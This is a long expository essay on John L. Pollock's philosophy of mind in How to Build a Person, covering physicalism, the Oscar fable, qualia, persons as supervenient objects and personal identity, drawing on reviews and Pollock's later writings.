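# John L. Pollock's How to Build a Person: the case that a machine could be a person

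## The book, its three theses and the story of Oscar

In *How to Build a Person* (1989), a book in the philosophy of mind, John L. Pollock argues that a machine could be a person. In his view, mental events such as pains and thoughts are physical events, people are physical objects, and a physical system that reasoned the way people do would also be a person. It would think, feel and be conscious, not merely behave as though it did. While writing the book, Pollock was also writing a computer program, OSCAR, and he expected its descendants to be persons in this sense.

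Pollock (1940–2009) took degrees in physics, mathematics and philosophy and spent most of his career at the University of Arizona. He worked in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what justifies a belief, and made his name with work on defeasible reasoning. In this kind of reasoning, new information may require a person to give up a conclusion. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red has good reason to believe it is red, but has to give up that belief after learning that a red lamp is shining on it.

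This background explains why Pollock blamed a defective philosophy of knowledge and reasoning for holding artificial intelligence back. *You will, Oscar, you will* (Osman, 1990), a review of the book in the *Spectator*, listed what the field then had to show: programs that checked credit applications, controlled the manufacture of special alloys or proved theorems, and nothing remotely like a human mind. Pollock later argued on his web page that artificial agents should draw rational conclusions and make rational decisions. A designer's untrained sense of what is rational is enough for an agent of limited scope, but a general-purpose agent requires a general theory of rationality, and developing one is a philosopher's job. Pollock thought philosophers would benefit too, because from an armchair they can test a theory only on simple examples, and they often misjudge even those. A running program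 can apply the theory to harder cases.

This has not held up as a forecast of how engineers would build capable machines. They made the strongest current systems by training them on very large amounts of data, without first writing down a theory of rationality. But Pollock's claims about what a person is do not depend on the forecast.

### The three theses

In the preface Pollock describes the book as a defence of "token physicalism, agent materialism, and strong AI", a phrase Banaji quotes in her 1992 review, *The physical and mental bases of thought*. Token physicalism is the thesis that each individual mental event is a physical event. Agent materialism is the thesis that persons, the things that think and act, are physical objects. Strong AI, in Pollock's sense, is the thesis that a physical system that adequately models human rationality is a person, by which he means "a thing that literally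 thinks, feels, and is conscious".

Strong AI depends on the other two theses. If token physicalism were false and a pain were an event in something non-physical, an engineer who had put all the right parts together would have no reason to think that any pain occurred in the result. If agent materialism were false and a person were an immaterial thing joined to a body, the engineer would have built, at best, a body. Osman holds that anyone who hopes to build a machine that is a person has to accept that people are machines.

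Showing that people are machines does not establish strong AI, however. Someone could accept that every human thought is a brain event and every human being a physical object, yet believe that only living nerve tissue can think. Pollock also has to show that whether a system can think depends on its organisation, not its material, and for this he relies on functionalism, explained below. Token physicalism does not establish agent materialism either. Events in a running word processor are events in the computer, but the word processor is not the computer, because the computer is still there after the user quits the program. Pollock drew this comparison years later, and it bears on whether a person is his body.

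According to *Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993), a critical notice in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, chapters 1 to 4 of the book contain the metaphysics: token physicalism, agent materialism, the dependence of the mental on the physical, and a form of functionalism. Chapter 5 is about the content of thought, or what makes a thought be about one thing and not another. The notice calls it "basically a digression", because on Pollock's account the computations in rational thought don't use the meanings of the thinker's mental representations. Chapter 6, "Cognitive Carpentry", presents the theory of rationality behind OSCAR and takes up 64 of the book's 189 pages.

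Pollock gives little space to opponents. Banaji admired him for getting on with his proposal without addressing the critics of strong AI at all. But readers who want a reply to John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding, will have to work one out from Pollock's positive account.

### The terms of the argument

Type physicalism, the stronger of two forms of physicalism about the mind, holds that each kind of mental event or state is a physical kind. Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, illustrates it with lightning. Every flash of lightning is an electrical discharge of a certain sort, and being a discharge of that sort is what makes it lightning. Similarly, pain might be the firing of nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage. But a creature with quite different nerves might also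 feel pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and because of it many of them returned to the weaker form, token physicalism.

Opening a window in a word processor illustrates the weaker view, token physicalism. Each time someone opens a window, that event is a physical event in a computer. But the same word processor runs on machines with very different circuits, so opening a window is not always the same kind of circuit event. Token physicalists think the same is true of pains. By 2005 Pollock had come to find this position odd, because it leaves unexplained why some physical events are pains and others are not.

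Functionalism is an attempt to say what all the pains have in common, given that it is not their physical make-up. On this view a mental state is the state it is because of the role it plays among inputs, other states and behaviour. Pollock's example from ordinary machinery is the carburettor, which feeds fuel to an engine. Carburettors differ a good deal in construction, so what makes something a carburettor must be how it works. Yet a broken carburettor feeds fuel to nothing, and it is still a carburettor. An account of how a kind of thing works, which Pollock calls a functional description, therefore has to allow for exceptions. He calls such a description "correct" where one might expect "true", and he says exactly what he means. A functional description is correct of things of kind A if there is a type of structure S, and a type of circumstance C that one can specify in physical terms,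 such that:

1. As tend to have structure S;
2. As tend to be in circumstances C;
3. the laws of nature guarantee that anything with structure S in circumstances C will fit the description, for as long as it keeps that structure and stays in those circumstances.

(This follows the 2005 version, which Pollock says makes only minor changes to the one in the book.) "Hearts pump blood" is correct by this test, even though a heart in a drained body pumps nothing. A functionalist about pain holds that being in pain consists of being in a physical state with the right functional description, roughly one that damage causes and that leads to avoidance. The physical state can differ between a human and a machine. In the book, Pollock offered a version of this view as an analysis of our mental concepts, but in 2005 he preferred to treat it as closer to a scientific discovery, like the discovery of what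 lightning is.

Qualia are the felt characters of experiences. Red things, for example, look a certain way, and green things look a different way. The computer scientist Drew McDermott observes that he might be able to build a computer that told red things from green ones, but that at first glance neither colour would seem to look any way at all to it. This is an obvious difficulty for a functionalist, and Pollock takes it on in the preface, where he promises that his machine will have qualia as well as desires, fears and intentions.

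The last term is supervenience, a kind of dependence. What a phone screen shows supervenes on its pixels, because two screens that match pixel for pixel show the same picture. A pixel or two can still change without changing what the screen shows, such as a cat. Pollock held that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that two beings exactly alike physically could not differ mentally. Supervenience alone does not make mental events physical. A dualist might accept it if he thought that laws of nature tied the states of souls to the states of brains.

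### Oscar and the Oscarites

Pollock introduces his view with a fable. The Engineers are a people whose inventions supply everything they physically need, and one of them decides to build something more ingenious than the usual machine. It is to sense its surroundings, learn from them and adapt, as an intelligent animal does. He names it Oscar. (Oscar in ordinary letters is the machine in the story; OSCAR is Pollock's program.)

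Oscar I has pain sensors, which respond to damage, and built-in fight-or-flight reactions. If something burns it, it pulls away. Pollock likens it to an amoeba and to the machines that the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed in 1960. Such a machine does badly in a dangerous place because it acts only once the harm has begun. To do better, it would have to predict harm, and for that it needs generalisations, such as that contact with flames sets off its pain sensors. Oscar I cannot form them because its pain sensors trigger the reaction directly. Nothing in the machine registers that they have fired, so it cannot use the firing as evidence.

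The Engineer fixes this by adding a sensor that monitors the pain sensors. Oscar II can tell when its pain sensors are active, connect this with the conditions around it at the time, and avoid those conditions later. Osman explains that detecting pain gets us away from the fire, but that we have to know our pain sensors are active if we are to avoid ending up there again. Pollock compares this stage to a worm, which learns to avoid what hurts it, whereas an amoeba only responds.

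Pollock credits Oscar II with a rudimentary self-awareness, but this means only that one part of the machine registers the state of another. A car does the same when a dashboard light comes on because a sensor is faulty. If Oscar II is any closer to being a person than the car is, it must be because it uses the information to learn and predict.

Oscar II still has a serious weakness. It reacts to the reflection of a machine-eating tiger exactly as it would to the tiger. It can sense a tiger but cannot sense that it is sensing one, so it cannot judge whether to trust its perceptual sensors. The Engineer therefore adds introspective sensors, which monitor the perceptual sensors, to make Oscar III. This machine can register that its visual sensors are in the state that tigers usually produce and, separately, after further investigation, that no tiger is there. Given enough such cases, it can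 generalise about when its sensors mislead it, and ignore the reflection. Pollock compares Oscar II to a bird that keeps attacking its own reflection until it is exhausted, and Oscar III to a kitten, which soon learns to ignore its reflection.

The kitten is only an illustration, and it is weak evidence. It might lose interest in the mirror just because attacking it achieves nothing, without noticing anything about its own eyesight. Pollock's point about Oscar III still holds. A machine that can sense its own sensors can learn about mirrors, and in the same way about fog, coloured lamps and a damaged eye.

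The story also reflects Pollock's epistemology, in which the step from "it looks as if there is a tiger" to "there is a tiger" is defeasible. To withdraw the conclusion but keep the evidence, a thinker must be able to register how things look as a fact in its own right, and Oscar II cannot. Banaji took Pollock to hold that awareness at several levels is necessary and sufficient for producing artificial intelligence. *Pollock on How to Build a Person* emphasizes rationality instead, which seems closer to the fable, where the Engineer adds each new sensor because the machine cannot learn what it needs to without it.

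Pollock then imagines a world populated by machines of this kind, the Oscarites, and supposes them intelligent enough to do philosophy. An Oscarite learns about its body through its outer sensors, as it might learn about any other object, and it uses quite different words for what it learns through its introspective sensors, such as how the tiger looks to it. We would say that the Oscarites sense the operation of their perceptual sensors, but they describe themselves as self-aware and conscious. Since they do not experience what they introspect as the workings of a physical device, some Oscarite will eventually ask how these inner events are related to bodily ones, and another will insist that they could not be the same. In the phrase that Banaji quotes, they "invent a mind/body problem". The Engineer who built them would find the problem easy, because he knows that an introspective sensor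 detects the activity of another sensor, and he knows what that sensor consists of.

At the end of the fable Pollock says that the Engineers are fictional but Oscar is real, and that we are the Oscarites. He means this literally. Human beings have pain receptors and sense organs, and can tell when these are at work. The Oscarites needed only these abilities and some intelligence to become puzzled about mind and body. If their puzzle arises because they have two ways of sensing the same physical events, ours may well arise in the same way, but the fable doesn't show that it does. The Engineer knows what the Oscarites' introspective sensors are sensing because he installed them. Nobody has a wiring diagram for human introspection, so Pollock needs a separate argument that the events we introspect are physical.

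## Are mental events physical events? Introspection and qualia

Pollock's argument begins with an ordinary case in which two senses reach the same thing. A person can learn that a ball is round by looking at it or by holding it. The two experiences are quite unlike each other, but nobody concludes that the ball has two shapes, one for the eye and one for the hand. Pollock thinks we have much the same reason to accept that a pain is an event in the nervous system. In the passages of the book that Banaji quotes, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

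1. Sight and touch give us different experiences of shape, but the experiences match. When a shape changes to the eye, it changes to the hand as well.
2. Because of this match, which Pollock calls an isomorphism, we are justified in judging that we see and feel one and the same shape.
3. Introspection could be a second way of sensing events that an observer could also sense from outside.
4. The mental events we introspect match events in the nervous system, as felt shapes match seen ones.
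5. So we are justified in judging that the mental events are those events in the nervous system.

Step 3 is only about what is possible, and Pollock supports it with the Oscarites, whose introspective sensors do detect physical events. Step 4 is about real human beings, and Pollock calls the match "presumed". In 1990, Osman could point to scans showing parts of the brain becoming active during mental arithmetic, but that match is much coarser than the one between the look and the feel of a ball.

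Pollock holds that the justification is "almost precisely the same" in the two cases, so that they "must stand or fall together". He thinks they differ in how obvious they seem because we regularly see the things we handle, while the nervous system is hidden inside the body. If we had transparent heads, and the events inside were large enough to see, he thinks token physicalism would be commonplace. It would seem no stranger than the fact that, when we move an arm with our eyes shut, what we sense is the arm moving.

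### A sensation and its feel

Someone with a transparent head might still object that a toothache throbs and hurts, and that nothing he can see in the mirror looks like that. Pollock answers by distinguishing a sensation from the feel of the sensation. A rock may feel cold and rough, but the rock is distinct from its feel. The sensation is the event that introspection detects, and the feel is how that event appears to introspection. The event in the nervous system need not resemble the feel, just as the look of a ball need not resemble its feel.

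Banaji introduces this distinction by calling the physical and the mental "quite distinct", which is a little misleading. Pollock holds that there is only one event, and he distinguishes that event from a person's way of sensing it.

The comparison with the rock has a weakness. A rock that nobody touches is still a rock, but it is much less clear that a pain could exist without feeling like anything. If hurting is part of what it is to be a pain, a physicalist has to account for the hurting too, and cannot set it aside as just the way the pain appears. Pollock could reply that the feel is a further physical event, such as an introspective sensor's response to a pain sensor. But the argument from sight and touch does not support this reply, because that argument is about the thing the two senses detect, and the hurting now seems to be part of the detecting.

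### Does a match show identity?

A dualist can accept the match. If laws of nature tied each brain event to an event in a soul, introspection and outward observation would agree just as well as if there were only one event, even in people with transparent heads.

Pollock's later discussion of lightning helps show what is missing. Benjamin Franklin's kite showed that an electrical discharge occurs when there is lightning, but not that the lightning is the discharge. Pollock thought we could establish that they are the same by finding that lightning occurs at a place when, and only when, the right sort of discharge occurs there. The ball passes this test easily, since the thing we see and the thing we hold are in the same place. Pains do not clearly pass it. A pain in the toe seems to be in the toe, although much of the activity that goes with it is in the brain, and a thought about lunch does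 not seem to be anywhere. We can tell by introspection when these events happen, but it is a poor guide to where. Brain scans therefore leave us in roughly Franklin's position, with evidence that mental and physical events occur together but not that they are the same events. So accepting the reasoning about the ball does not quite commit us to accepting the reasoning about mental events.

Physicalists usually add a further premise. *Function and Phenomenology* appeals to simplicity. It argues that if experiences just are certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, it is no surprise that the structure of experience matches the organisation of the brain, and there is no second set of things to explain. Simplicity favours identifying experiences with these functions only if doing so explains as much as dualism does, and a dualist will answer that it leaves out how experiences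 feel.

The causal argument in Papineau's *The Problem of Consciousness* is a better supplement. Its main premise is that earlier physical events fix the chances of every physical event. If so, the movement of a hand away from a flame has sufficient physical causes. We also believe that the pain made the hand move. These claims are compatible if the pain is an event in the brain. A dualist has to accept that pains do nothing, that the movements have two independent causes, or that physical causes are sometimes insufficient. None of these options is absurd, but each has a drawback. According to Papineau, physicalism became the dominant view only in the middle of the twentieth century because people did not generally accept the premise about physical causes until relatively recently.

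So most of the support for token physicalism comes from physics and physiology. The comparison with sight and touch has a more limited role, but it explains well how one event could seem to be two.

Banaji, a social psychologist, also liked this about it. She found the reasoning "enormously satisfying", partly because it suggested to her where dualism comes from. She had believed until recently that twentieth-century scientists would abhor any form of dualism, but then she began to notice what she called "closet dualism" in arguments about how unique consciousness is, or how baffling emotion is. She blamed this on a lack of knowledge about mental phenomena, and guessed that researchers who must study the physical and the mental together, such as psychophysicists, would be the least prone to it. She offered no survey to support the guess. Even if it is right, it explains why people believe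 in dualism and doesn't show that they are wrong.

McGinn gives a similar diagnosis in *Seeing Sensations*, but his version raises a problem for Pollock. He thinks the subjective and the objective are divided because we understand bodies through perception but sensations through introspection. If we could see sensations, he argues, we would understand the minds of bats as easily as their bodies and brains. This implies that seeing a bat's brain is not yet seeing its sensations. A transparent head would let us see the brain, but the dispute is about whether seeing the brain would amount to seeing the pain.

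### Two machines that see red

The feel of a sensation is a quale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, it is difficult to deny that qualia exist in the broad sense of the word. Philosophers disagree about whether qualia are intrinsic, meaning that an experience has them in itself, apart from its relations to anything else. This matters to functionalists, who want to define mental states by their relations.

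In his 1987 paper *How to Build a Person: The Physical Basis for Mentality*, Pollock denied that qualia have a purely functional description. He argued that a quale's only essential functional features are its rationality conditions, the rules for reasoning from it, and that these are "isomorphic for all qualia". For example, replacing "red" with "green" throughout the rule about the wall that looks red and the red lamp gives the rule for things that look green.

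Imagine two machines with the same cameras and the same program, except that the engineers have swapped two of the internal codes.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal code for a ripe tomato | 7 | 4 |
| Internal code for grass | 4 | 7 |
| Word the machine prints for the tomato | red | red |
| Discovery that makes it give up that belief | a red lamp | a red lamp |

The engineers make the swap throughout the program, so B has a 4 wherever A has a 7, and nobody can tell the machines apart by talking to them or giving them sorting tests. Each machine has introspective sensors that read its own codes, which raises the question of whether the tomato looks the same to both.

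A functionalist would naturally answer that it does, since in each machine red things cause the state and the state leads to the word "red". But Pollock did not count these causes as essential in 1987, presumably because grass could have produced the same look in a creature with different wiring. Without the causes, machine A has two codes whose rules have exactly the same form, so the rules don't determine that 7 is the code for red.

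Alternatively, how the tomato looks may depend on the code, or on the physical state that carries it. The tomato would then look to B the way grass looks to A. This is consistent with token physicalism, because every event in both machines is still physical, but it contradicts functionalism about qualia, because the machines work in the same way and have different qualia.

The rules probably don't have the same form for all qualia. Pain, unlike the look of red, gives a person a reason to get away from something. Even among colours, orange looks closer to red than to green. A functionalist could use facts like these to tell many qualia apart, and would fail only where two qualia had perfectly symmetrical roles. The argument also doesn't show that a machine would have no qualia. If all qualia do share rules of one form, being in a state with such rules might be enough to have some quale.

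Other philosophers doubt that Oscar would have qualia. Stubenberg's chapter *Oscar, the Unconscious Introspector* (1998) raises the worry that a machine might monitor its own sensors perfectly well without being conscious. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) puts the burden of proof on the doubter. We already have to judge whether other people are conscious, and anyone who accepts the evidence in their case needs a reason to reject it for a machine that is otherwise like us.

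In his book, Pollock promises a machine with qualia and defends a functional analysis of mental concepts, only two years after the paper denying that qualia have a functional description. Ausonio Marras notices this in *Pollock on How to Build a Person* and remarks that Pollock must believe the objection no longer holds, "but he does not tell us why".

A passage Banaji quotes from the book suggests an answer. Pollock writes that a person is a thing with "states that can be mapped onto our own" in such a way that the thing comes out mostly rational if we suppose the corresponding states to be the same. Machine A could pass this test, because its reasoning makes sense if we pair its 7 with our look of red and its 4 with our look of green. But its reasoning makes just as much sense if we reverse the pairing and swap its beliefs about red and green to match. So the test might support the claim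 that the machine has colour qualia, but it cannot show which ones, and Marras's complaint still holds for particular qualia.

By 2005, Pollock had stopped trying to analyse mental concepts by their roles, because he thought we get the concept of pain from introspection. But he proposed that, as a law of nature, every kind of mental state is accompanied by a state with a functional description. If this law covers the look of red, and the description mentions what the camera picks up, then the tomato looks the same to both machines. He did not return to his 1987 argument.

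### Pollock's second thoughts

The argument from sight and touch depends on regularities between kinds of events, at least within one person. A single pain and a single brain event cannot match in the way that step 4 requires, but we could observe that pains of a certain sort occur with brain events of a certain sort and vary with them. Token physicalists, however, hoped to do without an account of kinds.

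By 2005 Pollock had a similar worry about token physicalism. Physicists identify alpha particles with composites of protons and neutrons, and the evidence is that this explains the tracks the particles leave in a cloud chamber. Suppose someone said instead that alpha particles are disturbances in an ether, but that no particular kind of disturbance makes something an alpha particle. Some disturbances just are alpha particles and others are not. Nothing about the disturbances would then explain the tracks, and it is hard to see what could be evidence for the claim. Pollock thought token physicalism was "an odd view" for the same reason.

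Pollock still held that each mental event is a physical event, but he no longer thought this was enough, because identifying the events doesn't settle what the objects involved in them are. Someone could accept that a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge and still believe that the bolt is a strange substance thrown down by the gods, with the discharge flowing over its surface. Similarly, the onset of a pain is an event, but Pollock counts the pain itself as an object. He proposes that pains and thoughts are data structures, rather like files or open windows, in what this report calls the cognitive machine, the program-like system that a body runs when it thinks.

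Pollock also changed his account of introspection. In the fable, introspection is a sensor directed at another sensor, which makes it sound like an inner eye. In 2005 he described it as a set of feedback loops within thinking. We introspect pains for the same reason Oscar II does, and we introspect thoughts so that we can redirect our reasoning when it is going badly. We are aware of pains and thoughts and not of individual neurons because the loops have to respond to the states that matter for the next step in thinking, and those are the states of the cognitive machine.

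He used this account against two philosophers who were sceptical about mental states. Paul Churchland had argued in 1981 that we should talk about neurological states instead of mental ones. Pollock took the complaint to be that generalisations about the mind have too many exceptions to be good causal explanations. He replied that generalisations about neurons have exceptions too, since a nervous system is just as open to outside interference, and that a causal account of a car's steering is a good one even though steering sometimes fails. This answers the point about exceptions, but a critic could still say that our everyday mental vocabulary classifies brain events badly. Pollock would have to answer that by showing how well the vocabulary explains what people do.

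Pollock reads Daniel Dennett as holding that our beliefs about our mental states are a story we make up. Pollock replied that this treats introspection as an inner eye, which might or might not be looking at something real. If introspection is part of the cognitive machine, a full description of the machine already includes the states that introspection responds to. It is then a tautology that those states exist, just as it is that a computer has the windows its display represents. He added that introspection can still go wrong, because the description only has to hold normally.

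The tautology gives Pollock less than he needs. A progress bar may move forward on a timer, whatever the computer is doing. Some state of the machine drives the bar, but not the state the bar appears to show. Similarly, Dennett could accept that something in us drives our reports of pains and thoughts, but deny that it is much like what we report.

In the same discussion Pollock remarks that nobody could check for mental states by looking into a head with a microscope, any more than one could find the windows by rummaging around in a computer. This is in tension with his 1989 claim about transparent heads. The two can be reconciled only by weakening the earlier claim, so that an observer would see the events that are pains but would have to know how the whole system worked to tell which ones they were.

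## Is a person a physical object? Agent materialism

Even if every pain and thought is a physical event, we can still ask what has them. Pollock, an agent materialist, answered that a person does, and that a person is a physical object. But he denied that a person is his body. Philosophers since Descartes have often inferred from "I am not my body" that "I am something non-physical that lives in my body". Pollock wanted to accept the first claim without the second.

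Pollock asked about persons rather than minds because he doubted that the noun "mind" refers to an object. People do things for Mary's sake, but nobody concludes that Mary has an object called a sake. He thought the sentence "he changed his mind" gives no better reason to believe in an object called a mind.

Pollock thinks persons are physical because most of what people believe about themselves describes something physical. He believed, for example, that he lived in Tucson, weighed 170 pounds, was six feet tall and had a beard. A follower of Descartes will reply that these things are strictly true only of the body. We do sometimes reinterpret ordinary speech in this way. When a driver says "I'm parked round the corner", we take him to mean that his car is, because we already know that he is not a car. We would need a similar reason to reinterpret people's beliefs about their own weight and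 height, and the traditional one is that a person is not his body and so can't be physical. If Pollock can remove that reason, the ordinary beliefs can stand. He adds that we should expect evolution to produce creatures that think of themselves as physical, but this is weaker support because it would explain the belief even if the belief were false.

### The statue and the clay

To show how two physical objects can be in the same place, Pollock describes a sculptor who makes a bust of Nietzsche out of wet clay. The lump of clay was on her bench before the statue existed. If she crushes the bust while it is still wet, the lump survives and the statue does not. If she instead hollows it out to make it lighter, the statue survives but the original lump does not, because three quarters of the clay is gone. So the statue and the lump are two objects, although anyone asked how many things are on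 the bench would say one.

Pollock calls the statue a supervenient object. In his 2005 definition, such an object has a base, which is a series of other objects that each cover one stretch of its history. The base has to meet two conditions:

1. At each moment, the supervenient object coincides with the object that the series supplies for that moment.
2. The properties of the supervenient object depend on the properties of the objects in the series.

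The base of the bust might be the original lump on Monday, a smaller lump after the sculptor hollows it out on Tuesday, and a piece of porcelain after the sculptor fires it on Wednesday.

Houses and cars are supervenient objects too. A house survives the replacement of a few crumbling bricks, and an earthquake can destroy it while leaving the bricks intact. Pollock thinks such objects reflect our interests more than any deep division in the world. For example, customs officers who discover that a statue's clay contains an illegal drug will keep track of the lump of clay and ignore the statue. But he doesn't think all objects depend on our interests. Someone who drives past a dark shape in a field on two evenings can recognise it as the same thing without knowing whether it is a boulder, a dead animal or a camouflaged vehicle. Pollock's term for what the driver keeps track of is "simple object".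 We get statues and lumps by regrouping stretches of the histories of simple objects.

A person could be related to his body as a clay bust is to its clay. He would be where his body is and weigh what it weighs, but he and his body would stop existing under different conditions. Together they would weigh no more than the body alone, just as the bust and the clay together weigh no more than the clay.

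Marras disputes the first step. In *Pollock on How to Build a Person* he favours the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1975 suggestion that the statue is a "piece of clay in that shape", and he finds Pollock's reply to it beside the point. The suggestion fits our answer that there is one thing on the table, but the phrase is ambiguous. If it refers to the clay, which has that shape for now, it refers to something that survives being crushed, which the statue does not. If it refers to something that ends when the clay loses its shape, that thing is not the lump, and Marras has accepted Pollock's conclusion in different words.

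An opponent could say that nothing goes out of existence when the sculptor crushes the bust. Being a statue would then be a phase that a thing passes through, like being a teenager. This view is coherent, but it means giving up the natural belief that the same statue survives the hollowing. Applied to people, the view implies that being a person is a phase in the history of a body, which is the main physicalist alternative to Pollock's view.

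### Separating Oscar from his body

Crushing and hollowing are enough to show the difference for statues. To distinguish a person from his body in the same way, Pollock needed a case in which one survives without the other, and he constructed one for Oscar in the book. Marras reports Pollock's verdict in a note on the book but does not retell the story. Stories of this type usually move a person's memories and character into another body, as in the exchange of brains that the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described in 1963. In a simple version for Oscar, the Engineer would copy everything in Oscar's memory into a new machine, start it up and melt down the old one. The new machine would recognise the Engineer and carry on with Oscar's plans. If Oscar has survived, he is not the body that the Engineer melted.

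Pollock thought his example was probably the "best possible kind of example" for the purpose, but Marras notes that he also stressed "how weak an argument this example provides". An obvious weakness, which he may have had in mind, is that the story of the melted machine separates Oscar from his body only if Oscar survives. Someone who thinks that Oscar is his body will say that the Engineer destroyed him and made a good copy, and everything the new machine does is consistent with both descriptions. Marras calls the thought experiment "altogether inconclusive", and he is surprised that Pollock wanted to separate Oscar from his body at all.

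By 2005 Pollock was using a plainer argument. A person stops existing when he dies, but his body usually lasts for a while, so they are different objects. He adds in a note that people who believe in life after death should agree, because they think the person can outlast the body. This leaves out a third view, on which the person still exists but is dead. Mourners talk this way when they say they buried their grandmother. So this argument also depends on a judgement that an opponent can reject, though probably more people share it than have firm views about copied machines.

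Pollock later wrote that the book had essentially held, in different terms, that persons supervene on their bodies. This fits Marras's notes, in which Pollock discusses the statue and argues that Oscar is not his body. In 2005, Pollock presents the cognitive machine as the new part.

### Is this kind of supervenience too thin?

Supervenience in Pollock's sense does not require much. Any complex thing depends on its parts and their arrangement, so a garden shed supervenes on its planks. A critic may therefore feel that Pollock has told us nothing about persons in particular. The philosopher Joseph Margolis applied a richer conception to both persons and works of art. On his view, a person or a painting is embodied in a physical thing, but we cannot fully explain it in physical terms. The critic argues that if persons supervene on their bodies in this richer sense, then both token physicalism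 and agent materialism are false.

The complaint about thinness is accurate but is a weak objection, because Pollock wanted supervenient objects to be commonplace. He needs them only to block the inference from "not my body" to "not physical", and a shed is as good a counterexample to that inference as a statue. The rest of his theory, mainly his functionalism, has to explain what distinguishes a person from a shed.

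The appeal to Margolis assumes its conclusion. Defining "supervenience" so that persons resist physical explanation doesn't show that they do, and Pollock never used the word that way. The richer conception also probably doesn't contradict token physicalism, since a thing can be physical even if a physical description leaves out what we most want to understand about it. Donald Davidson, for example, held that each mental event is a physical event even though no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

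Works of art raise a difficulty for Pollock's definition, though. Suppose wind and rain happen to wear a lump of clay into an exact match for the bust of Nietzsche. Many people would say it is not a statue, because nobody made it as one. If so, whether something is a statue depends partly on facts outside the clay. Lynne Rudder Baker, whom Pollock named as having endorsed his view in 2000, includes this dependence in her account. According to *The First-Person Perspective* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from her book, a statue could not exist without its relation to an artworld, but the piece of marble that constitutes it could. Similarly, a person essentially has the capacity for a first-person perspective, while her body has it only contingently.

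Pollock could say that the sculptor and her surroundings, as well as the clay, determine what the statue is like. They are physical too, so this would save his materialism, but the clay alone would no longer be enough. The statue example doesn't settle whether persons also depend on things outside their bodies.

### Does the body think as well?

If a person and his body weigh the same because they coincide, we might expect them to have the same thoughts too. The body has a working brain, and it is hard to say what else it would need in order to think. But then there seem to be two thinkers wherever we would ordinarily count one, and it is unclear how either could tell whether it was the person or the body.

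Pollock thought it "very odd" to say that human bodies are in pain. On his account, the body's physical state makes it true that the person is in pain, but the pain belongs to the person. Similarly, he holds that a computer's physical state makes it true that three windows are open, but that having three open windows is a state of the word processor. This is not very convincing, partly because Pollock also allows that, in a sense, the computer manipulates the windows.

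Pollock might have done better to accept that the body thinks. If two coinciding objects can share one weight, a person and his body can share one episode of thinking, without there being two thoughts. He would still have to say whether "I" refers to the person or the body.

Pollock had worked on that question with the philosopher Jenann Ismael. In *So You Think You Exist?*, they argue that any sophisticated thinker needs a mental "I", a way of thinking of itself that does not rely on a description. Sight locates things relative to the viewer, and most goals are about what will happen to the one who has them, so a thinker needs the same "I" in both to combine what it sees with what it wants. But according to the abstract in Pollock's list of *Publications* (2013), the way "I" works in reasoning means that it cannot refer to the body or any part of the body, so if it refers to anything, it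 must refer to something non-physical. A robot that reasoned as we do would therefore believe "I exist" and presumably be wrong, and the abstract ends with the question of why we should think we are different.

Pollock admitted in 2005 that he and Ismael could not draw this conclusion, and that they had left their readers wondering what was wrong with the arguments. Supervenient objects offer a solution, because "I" can refer to something that is physical but is not the body. It is a little strange that he needed to rediscover this, since he had defended much the same view of persons in 1989.

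### Surviving a stroke

In 2005 Pollock first considered a simpler answer, that a person just is his cognitive machine, since the cognitive machine does the thinking and a person is the thing that thinks. He gave this up because of cases like strokes.

Pollock identifies a program-like machine partly by its machine table, which specifies the next state for each state and input. If the table includes T(s, i) = s*, a machine in state s that receives input i will normally go into state s*. A machine with a different table is a different machine. Suppose a stroke leaves a woman unable to retrieve the common nouns for vegetables but does no other harm. Her machine table has changed, so her old cognitive machine no longer exists, but nobody would say the same of her. Growing up also changes the table. Pollock points out that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, isn't fully developed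 until the age of three. Smaller changes probably happen all the time.

He concluded that a person is neither his body nor his cognitive machine. The machine supervenes on the body, and the person supervenes on the machine, or rather on a succession of slightly different machines, as the bust supervenes on different lumps of clay. Some of the cases he discusses come out like this:

| What happens | The body | The cognitive machine | The person |
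|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke removes the names of vegetables | survives | a different machine | survives |
| Death | usually lasts for a while | stops existing | stops existing |
| Almost complete dementia | survives | a different machine | no clear answer |
| A coma, followed by recovery | survives | drastically altered during the coma | the same person afterwards, but perhaps not there in between |

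The argument from strokes assumes that any change to a machine's table makes it a different machine. Most people would say that they have the same word processor after a small update, and if we applied that looser standard to cognitive machines, a person could be one after all. I doubt that this makes much difference, because a machine that could survive changes to its table would be very like the supervenient object that Pollock describes.

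### Remembering who one was

Philosophers have often looked for a rule for when an earlier and a later person are the same, and the most popular candidate has been some kind of psychological continuity. Pollock thought nobody had reconciled this with the fact that people sleep, lose consciousness and recover from comas. He also thought we don't need such a rule to recognise ourselves. People remember things in the first person. A woman remembers that she swam in a certain lake, not merely that somebody did, and her memory gives her a defeasible reason to believe it. If she also has reason to think only one person fits everything she remembers, she can conclude that she was that person.

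This explains how people find out who they were, but not yet what makes them right. Suppose the Engineer copies Oscar's memory into two new machines. Each remembers being Oscar and can conclude by reasoning that it was Oscar. They cannot both be right, since they are two machines with separate lives from then on. Learning about the copying would give each a reason to doubt its conclusion, but they could not tell from memory whether one of them was Oscar, or which.

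Pollock accepted that some questions about survival have no answer. Relatives of someone with almost complete dementia often feel that the person they loved has gone, but no sharp line separates this condition from ordinary forgetfulness. It is also unclear whether someone who recovers from a coma existed throughout it. Pollock saw nothing absurd in the idea that the patient stopped existing and came back. Similarly, he was inclined to say that a car taken completely apart and later reassembled did not exist while its parts lay on the garage floor.

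Pollock's explanation is that we recognise ourselves by defeasible principles, which always leave some cases undecided. As it stands, this is not enough, because a question that our principles leave undecided may still have an answer. A detective may have only defeasible evidence about who committed a murder, but somebody still committed it. Pollock needs the further claim that, for supervenient objects, nothing beyond our ways of keeping track of them settles whether they still exist. That is plausible for statues but harder to accept for persons. Someone facing an operation wants to know whether he will wake up from it, and he does not think the answer depends on how anybody keeps track of him.

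Pollock recognised that when the identity of a ship or a statue is unclear, we can simply decide what to say, but that people plan on the assumption that there is a fact about who they will be. He thought this assumption is built into the way we reason. The relatives of a man with severe dementia, for example, could agree to keep calling him the same person, but they still wouldn't know whether he was.

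## Would a machine built to reason be a person?

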